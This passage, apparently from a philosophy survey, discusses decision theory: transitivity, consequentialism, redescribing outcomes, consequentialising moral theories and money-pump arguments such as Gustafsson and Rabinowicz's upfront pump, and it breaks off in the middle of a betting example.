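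Frieda chooses by backward induction, predicting her later choices and then acting on her present preferences. Thoma calls this sophistication and asks why instrumental rationality should require both it and consequentialism. Suppose Frieda's attitudes to prospects are themselves among her ends, where a prospect is an assignment of prizes to tickets. Then it matters which prospects count:

- If they are the prospects still open to her, taking the certain million serves her ends. The initial gambles are no longer available, and it isn't clear why she should act as though they were.
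- If they are the prospects with which the problem began, she should take the gamble in the second problem, although she prefers the certain million to what is left of it. Machina held a view like this. He said that a risk someone has borne is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", which doesn't make it irrelevant.

The first standard supports only sophistication, and the second supports only consequentialism. If both kinds of attitude count, Frieda has conflicting ends and must find a compromise between them. This does not give her a reason to change her preferences to remove the conflict.

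I would not rest the case for Frieda on attitudes to prospects alone, and neither does Thoma.

If such attitudes are ends, it is hard to criticise anyone's choices under risk. Someone with a strong enough desire for certainty could rationally prefer a guaranteed prize to a prospect that pays more whatever happens. Thoma also imagines flipping a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. You could add extra candy, at no cost, for the friend on your left if she wins, but you might refuse because it would make their chances unequal. Rationality would then not even forbid choosing a prospect that is worse in some cases and better in none.

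So Thoma considers the alternative, on which only attitudes to outcomes count, and this makes more trouble for Frieda. Suppose that at the start of the second problem she can pay a small fee to commit herself to the gamble. She expects that she would otherwise take the certain million, so she pays. Whatever ticket comes up, she ends up with less than if she had taken the gamble without paying. The philosopher Katie Steele pointed out in 2010 that this is a stronger result than Hammond's, which shows only that Frieda ends up with a prospect she ranked lower at the outset.

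But Frieda can avoid this loss and keep her preferences. If only outcomes matter, instrumental rationality seems to leave some freedom about risk. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and must decide whether to give up 40 for a coin toss that might win him 100. Either choice seems reasonable. Similarly, Frieda would not be acting against her ends if she declined the fee and later took the gamble, even though she prefers the certain million. Teddy Seidenfeld would reply, much as Levi might, that she can't follow this plan because she won't take the gamble when the time comes. Thoma answers that she can't follow it only because she is sophisticated, and this standard doesn't require her to be.

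This defence is harder to extend to the professor. He takes no risk when he passes over C for A, and he acts against a preference between outcomes. Thoma discusses people whose preferences between outcomes shift under temptation, and says that choosing against such a preference seems instrumentally irrational in its own right. The professor could answer that his real ends are rank and money, and that instrumental rationality leaves him the same freedom in trading these off as it leaves the Cookie Monster in taking risks. Signing A would then have the same status as Frieda's gamble.

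### Avoiding predictable regret

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, gives the theorem a new motivation. He starts from an example of Leonard Savage's. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to order it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and realises he has made an error. Hammond is concerned with regret over foreseeable mistakes like this one. He excludes regret over bad luck and the unpleasant feeling of having had to choose.

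A regret function picks out the regrettable outcomes in each set of achievable outcomes. It may pick out none of them, but never all. With two outcomes, A ≻ B means that B is regrettable and A is not. Hammond calls an agent's preferences between pairs prerational if they fit a regret function that some way of behaving follows in every tree. Behaviour follows a regret function if, from each point in the tree onwards, it may lead to all the outcomes that aren't regrettable and to no others. He proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. So the professor and Frieda don't have prerational preferences, and neither does anyone who cannot compare two options.

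The idea that rational people avoid predictable regret is attractive. It counts against the single-minded professor, whose choices can lead him to a contract he would have rejected at the outset, but not against the easygoing professor, if he regards none of the three contracts as regrettable when all are achievable. When the dean offers B first, the easygoing professor signs it and doesn't regret it, given what he could have had. If he had waited, he would have signed C, which isn't regrettable when the only alternative is A.

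He still isn't prerational, because Hammond's definition also requires that acceptable moves could have led him to A. Avoiding regret supports only Ahmed's weaker condition, which the easygoing professor meets. To get Hammond's condition, we have to add that the achievable outcomes must fully explain which results are acceptable, which is the consequentialist premise of 1988 again.

Hammond contrasts his proposal with one by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who counts behaviour as irrational for a person if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of her choices. On Gilboa's view, people may differ in how much they value transitivity, just as they differ in how much they value wealth. Savage's car buyer is irrational by this test because he withdraws his judgement as soon as he thinks it over. A professor who understands the theorem and still stands by all three of his preferences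 would not count as irrational.

### Consequences without a utility function

Recent work on games also separates caring only about consequences from having a utility function over them. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, distinguishes two versions of the idea:

- Utility-based consequentialism: a utility function on consequences governs the player's preferences among strategies.
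- Preference-based consequentialism: the player's ranking of two strategies, given a belief about what the others will do, depends only on the probabilities of the consequences that the strategies would lead to.

Game theorists usually assume the utility-based version without comment when they write numbers at the ends of a game tree. Perea regards the preference-based version as the faithful translation of the original idea, and shows that it is weaker. Every player who satisfies the utility-based version also satisfies the preference-based one, but the converse can fail in a game with three players who don't observe all of each other's moves.

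The two versions differ in how strengths of preference add up. With a utility function, a player's strength of preference for x over y plus her strength of preference for y over z equals her strength of preference for x over z. Preference-based consequentialism guarantees this only for two strategies at a time, not for all strategies together. Perea also identifies conditions under which the two versions coincide, provided that the player's preferences have an expected utility representation and no strategy is weakly dominated. For example, it is enough that everyone observes all past choices, or that there are only two players and they remember what they did and knew.

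Perea's players have complete and transitive preferences for any given belief, so none has cyclic preferences. Still, the distinction is relevant to the professor. He considers only rank and salary when he compares two contracts but, like Fred with his lunches, lacks additive strengths of preference.

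## Redescribing outcomes so that everyone maximises

The easygoing professor looks like a rational agent who doesn't maximise and whose choices depend on more than outcomes. A common reply is that no such agents exist. If something besides rank and salary affects what he signs, he must care about it, and we should have included it in the outcomes. Once we include it, he has an ordinary transitive ranking, chooses a top-ranked option, and cares only about outcomes.

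### Home, Rome and the mountains

The standard example comes from John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991). Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument around it. Maurice would rather stay home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying home, he goes mountaineering. If H, R and M are the three options, his preferences are

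H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he turned down the mountains to stay home. Turning down Rome to stay home wouldn't look cowardly. So "staying home" covers two outcomes that he regards as different. Write H₁ for staying home when he could have gone to Rome, and H₂ for staying home when he could have gone mountaineering. His preferences are now

H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂,

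and the cycle is gone. Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent this ranking.

Politeness can produce a cycle in the same way. In one of Sen's examples, a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit, and her host gets the other. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but if the choice is between the two apples, she takes the small one. The cycle disappears if we treat taking the big apple and leaving the orange as a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving the small one.

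Redescription can also deal with preferences about risk. In an example from Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, a mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a fair coin to simply giving it to either of them. This isn't a cycle, but it conflicts with expected utility theory. If A and B are the outcomes in which Abigail and Benjamin get the treat, then u(A) = u(B), and the expected utility of the toss is

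½u(A) + ½u(B) = u(A).

So the toss can't be better than giving Abigail the treat outright.

The mother also has a problem after the toss. Suppose Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. If she acts only on her preferences among the options still open to her, he is right, and she will never hand over the treat. Most parents would refuse and tell him he has had his chance.

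We can make the mother a maximiser by distinguishing a child getting the treat after a fair toss from a child getting it because she picked that child. Suppose the first outcome has a utility of 1 and the second has a utility of 0, whichever child gets the treat. Then the toss has an expected utility of 1, and picking a child has a utility of 0. Once Abigail has won, giving her the treat has a utility of 1, and another toss can't improve on that, so the mother has an answer to Benjamin.

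### When an axiom forbids nothing

These redescriptions are plausible because we understand why someone might care about cowardice, politeness or fairness. But the method doesn't need a plausible story. Take any agent who is willing to choose something from every set of options, and include the set in the description of each outcome. For an option X in a set S, let

u(X from S) = 1 if the agent would take X from S, and 0 if not.

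Every choice she makes now maximises u. The ranking is complete and transitive, and her other choices can't conflict with it, because "A from {A, B}" is never available in any other set. For the professor, "A instead of B", "B instead of C" and "C instead of A" all score 1, and the contracts he turns down in those choices score 0. If someone chooses differently from the same set on different days, we can add the date to the description. A similar trick works for the dean's victim, if we rank "A less $60, after three swaps" above "A, having refused to deal".

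If outcomes can be redescribed without limit, then no behaviour violates transitivity. No behaviour violates Hammond's consequentialism either, because it applies only when two decision trees make the same outcomes achievable. If each outcome includes the tree that led to it, no two trees share an outcome, so everyone satisfies Hammond's condition. The reply therefore shows that the professor is a consequentialist only in a sense that applies to everyone, whatever they choose.

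Redescribing outcomes also creates a technical problem. The expected utility theorem requires preferences over every lottery on the outcomes. If "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is an outcome, the mother must have preferences about a lottery that is certain to produce it, even though Abigail could lose a fair toss.

Mamou calls the loss of content the emptiness problem, and Broome uses it to attack a popular view of practical reason. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own. Extreme Humeans believe only this, while moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Many defenders of decision theory as a theory of instrumental rationality hold a view like the moderate one.

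Broome argues that the moderate view collapses into the extreme one. After the redescription, transitivity requires Maurice to prefer H₁ to M and H₁ to H₂. But he never faces either choice, because H₁ is available only when the alternative is Rome. So his practical preferences, the ones that can guide a choice, may form any pattern. Moderate Humeans could avoid this result by saying that rationality requires Maurice to be indifferent between H₁ and H₂. But then a single preference could be irrational, which they deny.

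### Which differences may count

Broome thinks that we should restrict redescription anyway. As Mamou explains, he offers two ways of doing so:

- Outcomes count as different exactly when some difference between them could make a preference for one of them rational.
- We may describe outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires indifference between two outcomes unless there is such a difference between them.

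Suppose that looking like a coward can't make a preference rational. On the version that determines when outcomes are different, H₁ and H₂ are the same outcome, so Maurice's preferences are cyclic again. On the version that requires indifference, H₁ and H₂ remain distinct, but he must be indifferent between them. He can't be if he also has the preferences H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂ and satisfies transitivity, because he must then prefer H₁ to H₂. Either way he is irrational. If looking like a coward can make a preference rational, both versions allow his preferences to be rational.

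The argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* also needs a restriction on how outcomes are described. An agent with cyclic preferences might prefer A− to B, but prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A for free". She could then refuse the deal meant to exploit her and keep her cyclic preferences. Gustafsson answers with the principle of individuation by rational indifference, which treats two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that rationality requires indifference between A− and "A− when I could have kept A", so the agent can't use this difference to escape. His argument depends on whether past options and plans can give her a reason now.

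The principle is close to Broome's but seems slightly more permissive. Suppose a traveller prefers odd-numbered hotel rooms. If nothing about an odd number makes this preference rational, Broome would count an odd-numbered room and an otherwise identical even-numbered one as the same outcome. But if rationality still doesn't *require* her to be indifferent between them, Gustafsson would count them as different.

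Gustafsson also considers whether his principle is coherent, using the coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. If rationality required her to be indifferent in both cases, one lump and three would have to count as the same outcome, although she can taste the difference between them. The principle avoids this result if rationality allows her to prefer one of two cups that taste the same. That seems right, since she may want to eat less sugar.

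However, all these restrictions require a judgement about what it is rational to care about. To condemn the professor, a critic has to say that it is irrational to care whether contract C is on the desk. That may be true, but this is a criticism of one of his concerns and doesn't show that he serves his concerns badly. A critic who relies on it is no longer using a purely instrumental theory. Broome can accept this because he isn't a Humean, but it is a problem for anyone who defends transitivity as part of choosing good means to one's ends.

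James Dreier tried to save the moderate view in 1996. Mamou reports that Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying home because he cares about how the two options are related. If Maurice hasn't noticed the cycle, or has noticed it and doesn't care, he is irrational. If he does care, he should prefer H₁, staying home when the alternative is Rome, to M, going mountaineering.

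Mamou objects that this test picks out the wrong people. Mauricette has the same preference cycle as Maurice, but for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she always prefers the mountains to staying home. She also loves Rome, but going there makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed home. She fails Dreier's test because she doesn't prefer H₁ to M, yet her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's. The obvious repair is to split "Rome" for her instead of "home". Mamou thinks agents would then have to check too many imaginary comparisons to count as rational.

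Mamou defends the moderate Humean by arguing that decision theory assumes a description which already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't claim that both the three-outcome and the four-outcome descriptions do this. His preferences are intransitive, and he is irrational, if the three-outcome description is complete, but they are transitive if the four-outcome description is. Decision theory doesn't determine which description is right, so Mamou proposes a separate theory of representation to settle this. The moderate Humean therefore doesn't have to accept every redescription, but the hard question is now which ones that theory should permit.

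An instrumental theory has an obvious answer, which is close to Dreier's. Two outcomes are different if the agent actually cares about the difference, whether or not she ought to. This answer doesn't make transitivity empty, provided that we don't infer what she cares about from the same choices that we are trying to assess. Other choices can give us independent evidence. If Maurice minds looking like a coward, he should be willing to pay a little to receive an invitation to Rome instead of one to the mountains. He would turn down Rome and stay home without embarrassment, whereas he would feel obliged to go to the mountains. His willingness to pay would be evidence that he prefers H₁ to M, the comparison that seemed to have no practical consequences. (The test fails if he also thinks it cowardly to avoid the invitation.)

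The professor cares only about rank and salary, and B gives him the same rank and salary whether or not C is also on the desk. He would therefore pay nothing to sign B with C there instead of without it. So the only redescription that would remove his cycle distinguishes outcomes that he regards as the same.

Broome has a further argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to someone choosing a car. She compares A with B by speed, B with C by safety, and A with C by beauty. Either the other car affects how she sees the one in front of her, and the description of that car should include the effect, or it makes no difference to that car. Broome thinks transitivity should hold in both cases. But this assumes that every fully described option has its own degree of desirability. The professor rejects that assumption because he weighs the differences between contracts. The presence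 of C can affect how B compares with the other available contracts without changing B.

### Whether fairness can be an outcome

Almost everyone would agree that the mother may care about fairness. The difficulty is whether fairness can be part of an outcome if she is supposed to be a consequentialist. Verbeek (2001), in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues that it can't. He begins with the natural thought that instrumental rationality requires at least choosing the acts with the best outcomes. He then attributes to consequentialism the assumptions that considerations irrelevant to an agent's values should not determine her choices and that choice is forward-looking.

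The mother's preferences violate one of these assumptions. If she values only who ends up with the treat, the coin shouldn't affect her choice. If she values the fairness of the toss, then once the coin has landed, she is basing her choice on a past event. Adding "after a fair toss" to the description of the outcome makes her look like a maximiser, but she still refuses Benjamin because of that past event.

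Verbeek thinks the same assumptions exclude guilt, disappointment and regret. He concludes that these assumptions can't be requirements of rationality, because a rational person may take all of these into account. On his view, then, the mother is a rational non-consequentialist.

The argument seems stronger for fairness than for feelings. Disappointment happens after a choice, and a consequentialist can count it as a bad result, like a headache. We could ask whether the mother would be equally happy to pick Abigail in secret and convince both children that a coin had decided. If so, she cares about their feelings, which are ordinary consequences. If she objects that this would still be unfair, she cares about how Abigail got the treat.

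A consequentialist could reply that an outcome includes the whole history of the world, so past tosses count too. Many philosophers use the word this way. But then consequentialism no longer supports separability, the condition that only what can still be reached matters, so Benjamin no longer has an argument for a second toss. A critic of the mother therefore can't use the broad sense of "outcome" to show that everyone is a consequentialist and then use the narrow sense to show that she should ignore the past.

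People don't always behave like Machina's mother, though. *When Fair Isn't Fair*, by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people who had to choose before the uncertainty was resolved most commonly chose the alternative that was fair at that point. Afterwards, they switched to the one that was fair given what had happened. The researchers consider one explanation that keeps consequentialism and treats the switch as inconsistency over time, and another that gives up consequentialism. We can't tell from the switch alone which is right, because both describe the same choices.

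### Turning moral theories into rankings

Moral philosophers use redescription on a larger scale. To "consequentialise" a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that maximising gives the same verdicts about right and wrong as the theory. In the method Dreier described in 1993, we take whatever features of an act are relevant according to the theory and count them among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence.

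Some theories need a more complicated ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the case of Abe, who could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Most people think he shouldn't. But if broken promises are bad, two are presumably worse than one. The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking. Abe then ranks breaking his own promise as worse than two other people breaking theirs, while a bystander may rank these outcomes the other way round.

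Absolute prohibitions cause another difficulty. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how a consequentialiser could represent an absolute ban on lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. But then two lies are no worse than one. Dreier instead gives such violations lexical priority over everything else, as the lecturer did with her chance of dismissal. This makes two lies worse than one but violates continuity. A deontologist, someone who thinks it can be wrong to bring about the best outcome, may therefore maximise a ranking without maximising expected utility.

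Permissions to sacrifice your own interests need a different treatment. Suppose you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild one. Taking the aspirin yourself is better overall, but giving it away is better for the stranger, and both seem permissible. Self/other utilitarianism permits both, because it forbids an act only if some alternative's outcome is both better overall and better for people other than the agent. In effect, it uses an incomplete ranking and permits every maximal option. The permissions in Kamm's case of the rescue and the lunch date fit the same pattern, if the rescue is unranked against both alternatives.

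Philosophers such as Portmore pursue this project because they find it hard to give up the consequentialist idea that it can't be wrong to do what has the highest-ranked outcome. But they don't want to accept that we may kill an innocent person for a small increase in total pleasure. A flexible enough ranking lets them keep the idea and still say that the killing is wrong.

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) asks whether the method works for every moral theory. If it did, "an act is right if and only if it maximises the good" would mean no more than "an act is right if and only if it is right". Brown makes the consequentialiser's task as easy as he can by taking the outcome of an act to be an entire possible world and letting "the good" refer to whatever all and only right acts maximise. He compares this use of "the good" to the way chemists used "phlogiston" for whatever substance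 burning bodies release.

Even so, some theories cannot be redescribed as maximising. Brown divides consequentialism into three conditions and gives theories that violate each of them. Agent neutrality requires everyone to maximise the same good. The no-moral-dilemmas condition requires that there is always a right act. Dominance covers whatever else is needed for a single ranking to determine which acts are right.

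A theory that allows dilemmas can't always be redescribed as maximising a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. Suppose you have promised to spend the same evening with two different people, and the theory implies that breaking either promise is wrong, so that whatever you do is wrong. No such ranking can reproduce this verdict, because a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes always has at least one at the top, and bringing that outcome about would be permissible.

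Davidson and colleagues similarly thought that no choice among the three contracts would be rational for Mr. S, which makes his situation a dilemma of rationality. The general recipe for turning agents into maximisers can't represent this verdict either, since it works only if the agent is willing to choose something from every set.

The limit on agent neutrality is less secure. Egoism tells each person to promote their own good, so there is no single good that everyone should maximise, but a consequentialiser can represent it easily by giving each agent a separate ranking. Whether egoism resists consequentialising depends on whether a theory with many rankings counts as consequentialist. Hurley's *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown and argues that even standard theories, such as Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics, resist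 consequentialising. Hurley requires the new theory to be a substantive version of consequentialism and to give the same verdicts as the original.

### Describing a maximiser and deliberating like one

Even if a consequentialiser finds a ranking that fits a person's choices perfectly, it doesn't follow that the person acts for the sake of outcomes. Nida-Rümelin (2005), in *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik*, holds both that consequentialism is false as a theory of rationality and that rational action maximises subjective value. In his example, a person can perform one of three acts, each certain to lead to a different state of the world. She prefers state x to state y, and y to z. But the act that leads to x is theft, so she performs the act that leads to y.

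Her preferences among states are transitive, and so are her preferences among acts. If we give the act leading to y a value of 2, the act leading to z a value of 1, and the theft a value of 0, she maximises subjective value. But standard decision theory identifies each act with its possible consequences and their probabilities. If the theft is identified with its certain consequence, state x, she seems to prefer x to y and also y to x. Nida-Rümelin thinks it unacceptable for a theory of rationality to exclude someone who obeys the commandment not to steal.

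A consequentialiser would add the theft to the outcome and say that she prefers y to "x by theft". This fits her choice, but she may still prefer x to y as a state of the world, and she would be glad to learn that x had come about without her stealing anything. She also need not be trying to minimise the number of thefts in the world. The rule against stealing excludes one of her possible acts, and she compares the consequences of the others.

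Nida-Rümelin's argument helps the professor less, because it assumes that rational preferences are complete and transitive. He defends completeness by arguing that a rational deontologist can't refuse to act, so what she does reveals a preference. But she might have to choose between two options she can't rank, as Buridan's ass does. Still, his deontologist is a clear case of someone who maximises without choosing by consequences alone.

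Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, also thinks that deontologists can use decision theory. He includes the act itself in the outcome and treats utility as a neutral measure of how strongly reasons support an outcome. But he notes that the usual arguments for maximising expected utility don't suit deontologists. One argument is that maximising produces the most utility in the long run, but a deontologist won't accept that long-run benefits justify wronging someone now. Another relies on a representation theorem, and Lazar objects that its axioms require only consistency, which a moral monster could achieve. He also expects deontological choices under risk to violate transitivity.

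His other objection to relying on a representation theorem is that it can't guide a decision. If utilities are only numbers constructed to fit an agent's preferences, she can't use them to work out which act maximises expected utility until she has made up her mind. This may not matter to an adviser or an economist, since they want to predict or summarise what she does, but the agent herself needs some other way of deciding.

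Brown's definition of consequentialism also leaves this open. It requires only that the right acts are the ones that maximise the good, and doesn't imply that they are right *because* they do, or that anyone should aim at maximising. Trying to fall asleep, for example, often makes it harder. Someone who refuses to lie because God forbids it and someone who refuses because lying makes the outcome worse can agree about every act for different reasons.

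The professor's choices also fit a ranking if we include the available contracts in each outcome and assign the ones and zeros afterwards. But he can't use those numbers to decide what to sign. To know whether "B from {A, B, C}" scores 1 or 0, he first has to decide whether B is acceptable, and he does that by applying the uncovered-choice rule to his preferences about rank and salary.

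## Money pumps and what they assume

To show that the professor fails by his own standard, a critic needs a result that the professor himself counts as a waste. Hammond's theorem doesn't supply one, because the professor may not care that the arrangement of the drawers affects which contract he signs. But he does care about ending up with A−, which is contract A less a small payment to the dean, because he prefers A to A− and gets nothing in return for the payment. A money pump argument tries to show that his cycle would lead him to A− even if he knew exactly what was coming.

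### How foresight stops the dean

The standard pump is the dean's original series of swaps. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the last swap costs anything and that the meeting ends if the professor refuses an offer. The dean offers C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. If the professor treats each offer as the only one he will ever get, he accepts all three and ends up with A−.

This proves little if he doesn't know which offers are coming, since anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. So suppose the dean tells him everything. He can then use backward induction, as Frieda did, starting from the last offer:

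1. At the third offer he would choose between A− and B, and he would take A−.
2. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A−, while refusing it leaves him with C. He prefers C, so he would refuse.
3. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, while refusing it leaves him with A. He prefers C, so he accepts.

He ends up with C and pays nothing. If he preferred A− to C, he would foresee that accepting the first offer would lead him to accept the second and end up with A−, so he would keep A. Rabinowicz proves that no pump of this form, however many offers it contains, can leave such an agent with something he likes less than what he started with. The agent correctly predicts where the first swap will lead, so he accepts it only if he prefers that result to what he already has.

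A good plan isn't enough without this kind of prediction. Suppose the professor applies the uncovered-choice rule to the four possible results, finds B acceptable, and accepts two offers to get it. When the third offer comes, he can no longer get A, and he prefers A− to B, so he takes A−. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this naive choice, because he picks a plan without asking whether he will stick to it.

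### A dean who keeps asking

In 1995 Rabinowicz argued that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences from money pumps. Two years later he found a pump that works despite their foresight, which he published in *Money Pump with Foresight*. In this version, if the professor refuses an offer, the dean repeats it the next morning, and there are three mornings in all. Each swap moves the professor one step around the cycle, from A to C to B to A−.

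On the last morning he will accept whatever the dean offers, because he prefers it to what he has and nothing comes after it. On the second morning, he therefore expects to make two more swaps if he accepts and one if he refuses. He prefers the result of two swaps to the result of one, so he accepts. The same reasoning applies on the first morning, so he makes all three swaps and ends up with A−.

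The argument's weak point is its assumption about what he expects of himself after a mistake. Suppose he predicts that if he accepts on the first morning, he will foolishly refuse everything afterwards and be left with C, but if he refuses, he will end up with B. He prefers B to C, so he should refuse. Accepting would therefore be a mistake, and the foolishness he predicts would only follow that mistake. So he can be perfectly rational, trust himself to stay rational until he makes a mistake, and still escape the pump. To rule this out, we would have to assume that he must go on trusting his own rationality even after he has acted irrationally, which is implausible.

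### Paying the dean to leave

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this weakness with a different series of offers. In the upfront pump, the professor holds A, and the dean offers to swap it for A−, then for B, then for C. He makes each offer only if the professor has refused the previous ones, and the meeting ends as soon as the professor accepts. If the professor refuses all three, he keeps A and his money. The table works backwards from the last offer:

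| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accepts, because C ≻ A |
| Second: B for A | B | C, by accepting the third offer | Accepts, because B ≻ C |
| First: A− for A | A− | B, by accepting the second offer | Accepts, because A− ≻ B |

So he pays the dean at once, although he could have kept A for free by saying no three times. Strangely, he is paying to avoid two offers that would have cost him nothing.

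Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the meeting. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that we therefore need only assume that, as long as the professor has made no irrational choice, he stays rational and trusts himself to stay rational until he makes one.

Suppose he can reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. He would still be rational there, so he would take C. He can foresee this at the second offer, so it would be irrational to refuse B, which he prefers to C. But he can reach the third offer only by refusing B. So he can't reach it without choosing irrationally, and at least one of the first two refusals must be irrational.

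Now suppose he can reach the second offer without choosing irrationally. Then refusing the first offer is not irrational, so refusing the second must be, and he would accept B. He can foresee this at the first offer, and he prefers A− to B, so refusing A− would be irrational. This contradicts the supposition, because he can reach the second offer only by refusing A−. So refusing the first offer is irrational, and he has to pay. Neither step relies on what he would do after a mistake.

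The pump works for longer cycles too, with one offer for each option. The dean can also raise his price by adding earlier offers. He could first offer A for slightly more than the payment in A−, then B and then C for the same payment as in A−, and finally A− itself. If equal payments don't change the professor's preferences among the contracts, he prefers each of these offers to the next, so he accepts whichever comes first. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a version in which the victim pays more than $1,000,000. *A Deluxe Money Pump* answers the appeal to foresight differently, by applying dominance reasoning to a modified pump.

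### The premises

In plain words, the argument from the upfront pump assumes the following:

- Waste: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free by turning down every offer.
- Small costs: if you prefer one option to another, you would still prefer it at some small cost.
- Foresight: as long as you have made no irrational choice, you should take into account what you would rationally choose later.
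- Separability: what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what you can still reach from there.
- Possibility: someone with these preferences could face such a series of offers.
- No rational luck: if some preferences would force you to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The premise about waste connects the argument to the professor's own standard. It doesn't specify which contract he should sign, and even the easygoing professor, who violates Hammond's consequentialism, can accept that he shouldn't pay for a contract he already holds.

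However, the premise has to be narrow, because it isn't always irrational to end up with less than one could have had. Someone might be given an endless series of offers, each of which adds a little money to what she holds. She may stop at any point and keep the money, but if she accepts every offer, she has to give it all back and pay a fee. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later, so she has to give up a sure gain even if her preferences are transitive. Gustafsson therefore calls it irrational only to pay an exploiter for something one could have kept by walking away.

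This distinction is slightly awkward in an argument about the agent's own standard. The professor is equally poor whether he pays $20 or fails to collect it, and he has no particular interest in whether the dean profits. Restricting the premise to finite series of offers would be simpler, because an agent with a transitive ranking can always avoid such losses in a finite series. The upfront pump has only three offers, so this restriction would not help the professor.

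The premise about small costs rules out a professor who claims to prefer A to B but wouldn't give up a cent to get A instead of B. The cost need not be money. *Rational choice* notes that people usually want money for the options it gives them, and suggests using seconds of pain instead.

Possibility is harder to establish when an agent's preferences depend on which alternatives are available. Suppose Maurice, who fears looking like a coward, prefers mountaineering even to staying home with Rome as the only alternative. Nobody can offer him that choice, so nobody can run the pump on a cycle that includes this preference. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may reasonably care about cowardice but not about whether Rome was the alternative. The relevant option is then "staying home without being a coward", and someone can offer him a choice between that and mountaineering. The professor's cycle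 doesn't raise this problem, because the dean can offer any two of the contracts.

### From cycles to full transitivity

The upfront pump doesn't work directly on the coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She prefers three lumps of sugar to one but is indifferent between two lumps and either of the others, so she has no strict preference at some of the steps where the pump needs one. But small payments can create a cycle. Suppose she would pay more than 10 cents to have three lumps instead of one, and consider these cups:

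- three lumps, less 10 cents
- one lump, at no cost
- two lumps, less 5 cents

She prefers the first cup to the second for its taste. She can't taste the difference between the second and the third, so she prefers the second, which is cheaper. For the same reason, she prefers the third to the first. These preferences form a cycle, and the upfront pump works on them.

This extension assumes that if someone is indifferent between two options, adding any small cost to one of them makes them prefer the other. That assumption is itself a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent if the trip to Boston cost $1. Gustafsson answers that this kind of indifference behaves like a preferential gap, and he has a separate money pump for gaps.

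He also has a way to create a cycle without assuming that small costs break indifference. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, ranks B at least as high as C, and ranks C at least as high as A. She can choose between tickets for a draw like the one for Fred's lunch:

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Ticket 1 gives her something at least as good as ticket 2 whatever the colour, and something she prefers if the colour is red, so ticket 1 dominates ticket 2. In the same way, ticket 2 dominates ticket 3, and ticket 3 dominates ticket 1. If she prefers each ticket to the one it dominates, her preferences among the tickets form a cycle. This argument won't convince Baumann, who gives up this dominance principle for people with intransitive preferences.

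Both routes to full transitivity also assume completeness. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but be unable to rank A and C. Her preferences aren't transitive, yet she isn't required to accept C at the third offer, so the pump doesn't force her to pay. Gustafsson needs a separate argument for completeness to rule out such preferences. The case against cycles doesn't depend on that argument, because an agent with a cycle ranks every pair of options that the pump uses.

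### Exploitable but rational

Rabinowicz invented the pump with the persistent dean, but he doesn't think it shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. He thinks that we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its effects, and that cyclic preferences can have good grounds.

One of his examples, from Schumm, involves three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a blue, a green and a red ball. A shopper can see a difference between boxes A and B only in the blue balls, and she likes A's better. She can tell B from C only by the green balls, where she likes B's better, and C from A only by the red balls, where she likes C's better. She prefers a box if it looks better in one colour and no worse in the others. This rule is hard to object to, yet it leads her to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. She could discover hidden differences in shade by comparing two boxes with the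 third, but these need not matter to her if she cares only about how the boxes look side by side.

Rabinowicz also uses an analogy with belief. Suppose a woman thinks that a brainwashing tonight may make her too sceptical about some hypothesis H. Let E be the event that she gives H a probability of 1/2 tomorrow. She now thinks that E has a probability of 1/5, and that if E occurs, the probability of H is really 3/4. A bookmaker sells her two bets today that are fair by her present probabilities:

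- The first costs 1 and pays 5 if E occurs.
- The second costs 15 and pays 20 if H is true, with a full refund if E does not occur.

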